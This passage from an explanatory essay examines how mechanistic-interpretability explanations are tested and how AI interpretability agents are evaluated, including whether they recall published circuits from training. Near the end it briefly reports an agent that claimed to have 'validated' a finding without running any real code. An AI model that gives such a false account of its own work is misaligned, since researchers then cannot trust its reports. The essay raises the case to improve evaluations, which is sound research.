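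*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a trained network has a single ideal explanation. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, Méloux's results show that current tests are too weak to identify the ideal explanation, not that there isn't one. They also think that the best explanation for a researcher depends on the concepts the researcher already has and what they want to use the explanation for.

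### Which replies work in practice

The easiest response is to restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. If it doesn't, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Researchers can at least try several maps on both trained and untrained versions of a network. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most complex map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear map intuitively more believable, though they cannot justify the intuition formally.

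Tests on new inputs are probably the most useful, because they need no theory of how the network stores information. Sutter and colleagues trained their complex map on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another. But the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters, because their maps had generalised well to new sentences that used familiar names.

Comparing rival algorithms works best when they predict different answers to the same swap, as the boundary and midpoint algorithms do in the example above. Researchers can compare only algorithms that someone has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose them. Wu and colleagues tested four and acknowledge that many more exist.

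Another weakness is that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers. Palumbo and colleagues point out that it does not directly test whether the network's internal representations match the algorithm's. Their step-by-step checks take more work but could rule out some explanations that pass every swap test. For a task like price tagging, a researcher could reasonably use a linear map, several rival algorithms, an untrained control and unfamiliar prompts. Together these make a coincidence much less likely, but they cannot prove that the explanation is unique.

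### When to start from a schema

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides research on networks into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers start with a network's components and identify their roles, as the curve team did in cataloguing neurons. In concept-based interpretability, they start with roles and identify components that fill them, as Wu and colleagues did in their search.

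Sharkey and colleagues think reverse engineering is necessary because networks may solve problems in ways that people would not. One of their examples is modular addition, where a list of candidate algorithms based on how people add would probably not have included rotation. They also warn that probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's activity, can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. Similarly, testing for a hypothesized algorithm's variables can find only the variables that researchers thought to look for.

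The division is not absolute. Sharkey and colleagues note that an ordinary circuit search also begins with a human idea, because a researcher chooses the task. The indirect object team chose its task but left the roles of individual heads open, which let it find the negative and backup heads. Wu and colleagues looked only for the variables they had named, so they had no comparable way to find an unexpected part.

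Starting from a schema therefore seems reasonable when the question is narrow, such as whether a model checks a lower limit, and when researchers can define each variable precisely enough to generate thousands of swaps. It also helps if the plausible algorithms are few and easy to tell apart. But if researchers want to discover how an unfamiliar network works, a high score for the first algorithm they think of gives them little information about what else the network is doing.

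### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva, whose 2026 study compared sorting and counting solutions to a list problem, also applied their way of comparing networks to language models. For each network, they make variants by altering components outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the network's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If p is the proportion of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

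congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, giving a score near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for the indirect object task and Pythia models use another. Sun and Toneva's scores agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion, which would save much of the work of searching the larger model.

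The method has limits as a shortcut. Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter, so someone had to search each model first. They measured similarity with linear maps, which relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned. Two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers could not explain why. If several interpretations fit the smaller model equally well, showing that the larger model is equivalent to it does not help a researcher choose between them.

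## AI agents that already know the published circuits

Researchers have started using AI agents to analyze circuits. These agents are language models that choose experiments, run them with software tools and interpret the results. The usual test is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. But the language model may have read that explanation during training. An agent that remembers the published explanation can still run sensible experiments, so a high score doesn't show whether it worked out the explanation or recalled it.

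In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They used six published circuits: the indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the Coloured Objects circuit in GPT-2 Medium, and circuits for comparing years, completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box.

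### How the agent worked

The agent did not have to find the circuits. It received 20 prompts for each task and a list of the circuit's components, and had to explain what each component does. It studied one component at a time, in rounds:

1. Interpret the results of the previous experiments.
2. Propose several hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose the next experiments and state the purpose of each.

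The agent stopped when it was satisfied with a hypothesis. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles, without running more experiments.

The agent could look up attention weights, patch a component's output, list the tokens in a prompt, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for words. It wrote many of its own prompts. For head 9.9, one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, it tried verbs other than "gave" and sentences with three people.

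Unlike path patching, none of these tools traces a connection between two heads. The agent concluded that head 9.9 picks out the person who is not acting. In the original account, the S-Inhibition Heads do much of this selection by steering the Name Movers' attention. The agent seems to have credited head 9.9 with what other heads do because it studied that head alone.

GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published roles. Over three runs of every task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Haklay and colleagues describe the agent's scores as competitive, though it did not consistently match the human analyses. Some of the matching was also easy because, in the circuit for comparing years, all the attention heads share one published role and all the MLP blocks share another. A component's type is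 therefore enough to identify its role in that circuit.

### A single pass did about as well

The team also built a version of the agent that could not choose its experiments. It received a fixed set of results from the same tools, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and explained each component in a single pass. It scored about as well as the full agent.

This could mean that a standard set of results contains most of the information needed to explain these circuits. The scoring may also be too coarse to reward better experiments, since it gives no credit for ruling out a rival explanation. Or Claude's prior knowledge may have helped both versions equally. The comparison is not enough to determine which of these explanations apply, but it shows that a good score is poor evidence that the agent found the answer through its own experiments.

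*Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar result for explaining single features. Its agent only matched the scores of Delphi, a library that explains features without an agent. Human experts scored worse than both, which is a reason to doubt the scoring as well as the agents.

### What Claude knew in advance

To check for memorization, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run experiments or search the web. Their version of the circuit had 18 heads in six classes, because they left out the Backup Name Movers. In the answer they print, Claude named the original paper and listed every head in five of the six classes. Its only mistakes in those five were two extra heads among the Duplicate Token Heads.

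GPT-5 could also describe the circuit from memory, but less accurately. It wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic and described head 10.7 as lowering the score of the subject, "John", when the head lowers the score of "Mary". GPT-5's memory probably mattered less than Claude's, because GPT-5 was the judge and was given the published roles anyway.

The agent's work gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, although the single-pass version once called head 9.9 a "name mover". Both versions also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could largely recite, so an imperfect score does not prove that an agent worked without help from memory.

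Claude showed a different kind of prior knowledge on the box-tracking task. It said every time that it did not recognise the circuit, but from one example prompt it guessed that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and late heads find the right box and copy its contents. This guess broadly agrees with the published account.

Claude seems to have adapted this guess from circuits it knew. It mentioned the indirect object circuit as a similar case and placed the final step in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small. The published circuit is in LLaMA-7B, where the heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29. Claude had a plausible outline of the steps but did not know which parts of the model carried them out.

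### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tested how much Claude relied on its experimental results. They shuffled the results from each tool and mixed them with the real ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. On the indirect object task, both versions performed almost as well up to about α = 0.7 as they did with the real results, and much worse beyond that. Memory alone therefore cannot explain their scores, because noise in the experiments would not affect an agent that only recited the paper.

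The results for α below 0.7 are ambiguous because Claude may have relied on memory or identified the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives a name an attention weight of 0.8 and every other token almost none. At α = 0.7, the name keeps a weight of about 0.24, while shuffling gives some other token about 0.56. A single prompt would be misleading, but if the false peak falls on a different token in each prompt, the name still stands out over ten prompts.

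The test also cannot show where a hypothesis came from. An agent could remember that head 9.9 is a Name Mover, look for evidence of this, and abandon the idea when scrambled results contradict it. In Darden's terms, the test shows that Claude used evidence to evaluate hypotheses, but not how it constructed them.

This is why recall is hard to distinguish from discovery. An agent that remembers the Name Movers will check where a late head attends, find that it attends to a name, patch the head and report success, but an agent that has never heard of them might run the same experiments. Complete logs are normally good historical evidence, but they contain only what the agent wrote, and Claude did not write that it knew the circuit. Tests are more informative when memory would give the wrong answer or no answer.

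### When the published account was doubtful

The agent sometimes disagreed with the published account, which suggests that it was not only repeating the literature. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. This makes the label doubtful but does not refute it, because the label came from the indirect object task, where the head may behave more regularly.

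The results from both versions also conflicted with some of the labels in the box-tracking circuit. The published account describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. When the team checked them on 500 examples, only 12 gave the correct object the most attention more than half the time. Head 24.5 gave the correct object the most attention in 17 per cent of cases, and its output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66 per cent.

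An agent scored on how well it replicates published findings would lose points for describing a head more accurately than the published account does. That account may be only a first approximation, as "Negative Name Mover" was for head 10.7.

### Exchanging heads with the same role

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. They measured how much each exchange changed the next-token probabilities, then averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

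They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads:

score for one head = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages over all the heads in each circuit:

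| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored much better than random ones, so the measure reflects something real about the circuits. It can also help researchers choose among several runs of an agent. The agent's best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, well above the published grouping.

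But the measure evaluates only the groups, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. It could also recite the published groups from memory and get the same score as the researchers who discovered them. Two heads that barely affect the output might look interchangeable because exchanging them changes little. That could be a problem for backup heads, which often do nothing until another head fails. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and do not claim that it solves the memorization problem.

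### Circuits that the agent could not have read about

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small artificial circuits to try to avoid memorized answers. Each came from a short program compiled into a transformer, so the researchers knew what every component was supposed to do. They left out the indirect object task because a model might have memorized it. The networks were already public, but the descriptions of their components were new.

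Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. The best of four language models identified the overall task in 83 per cent of cases. Without the testing stage, this fell to 69 per cent. For the other three models, the drop was 1 to 10 percentage points. Experiments therefore helped more clearly than in Haklay's comparison, though the benefit was small for two of the models.

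Agents could still get the right answer without good evidence. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent that uses the same language model. Both identified 76.7 per cent of the tasks, but Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar failure, in which an agent "validated" its finding on an indirect-object-style problem without running any real code. To catch such failures, *MechEvalAgent* also checks whether an agent's code follows its plan and whether its results support its claims.

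Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper describing the circuit appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the language models used in HyVE. It also did not give the roles of individual components, so the team worked them out in their own experiments. HyVE explained 8 of the 10 components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 with GPT-5.4 and only 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

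One of the successful explanations began with a wrong guess. Claude proposed that head 16.1 was a main carrier of the third number, but ablating it made no difference. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and ablated it together with two other heads that carry the same number. Accuracy fell further, as this hypothesis predicted.

Claude could not easily have remembered this head's role, and it changed its conclusion because of an experiment. However, it could have learned about backup heads from earlier papers, including the one on the indirect object circuit. An agent studying an unpublished circuit cannot recall the answer, but it can still apply a familiar schema. Human researchers do the same, and this is a problem only if the agent accepts the schema without testing it.

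The study does not separate speed from recall. Running HyVE with Claude cost about $1.76 per artificial circuit, but the study did not measure how long a person would have taken. It also included only one natural circuit from after the cut-off, and no matching one from before it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) shows what a better comparison might look like. Its agents reproduced five social-science papers from before their cut-off and five from after. They did slightly better on the later papers, but the difference was not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect of memory. A version for circuits would also need to record how long people and agents take on each circuit.

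### Newer agents

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on finding features. Each agent had to search 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept, such as cats or the Portuguese language. A model may know how a Portuguese feature should behave, but it is unlikely to remember the feature's number. The best agent scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for features experts had chosen.

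The agents designed some good tests. Claude Opus 5 rejected a possible "cat" feature because the feature responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. But in the Portuguese task, the same model chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English test sentence than to the Portuguese one. On a famous circuit, an agent could recall the right conclusion from memory, which would hide this kind of mistake.

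Other researchers deliberately give their agents the literature. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws hypotheses from a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. Without the database, its hypotheses were less varied. The researchers tested how reliably the system runs experiments by having it reproduce 16 existing papers, but it may have recalled the published results instead of deriving them from its experiments.

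They also report a new finding from the system, that some attention heads in Pythia-1B help the model track what other people believe. Ablating one of these heads reduced the model's accuracy at reporting someone else's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, but its accuracy on the facts themselves only from 78 to 71 per cent. If no earlier paper describes these heads, the system cannot have copied the answer, but it still chose and checked the hypothesis using methods people had already developed.
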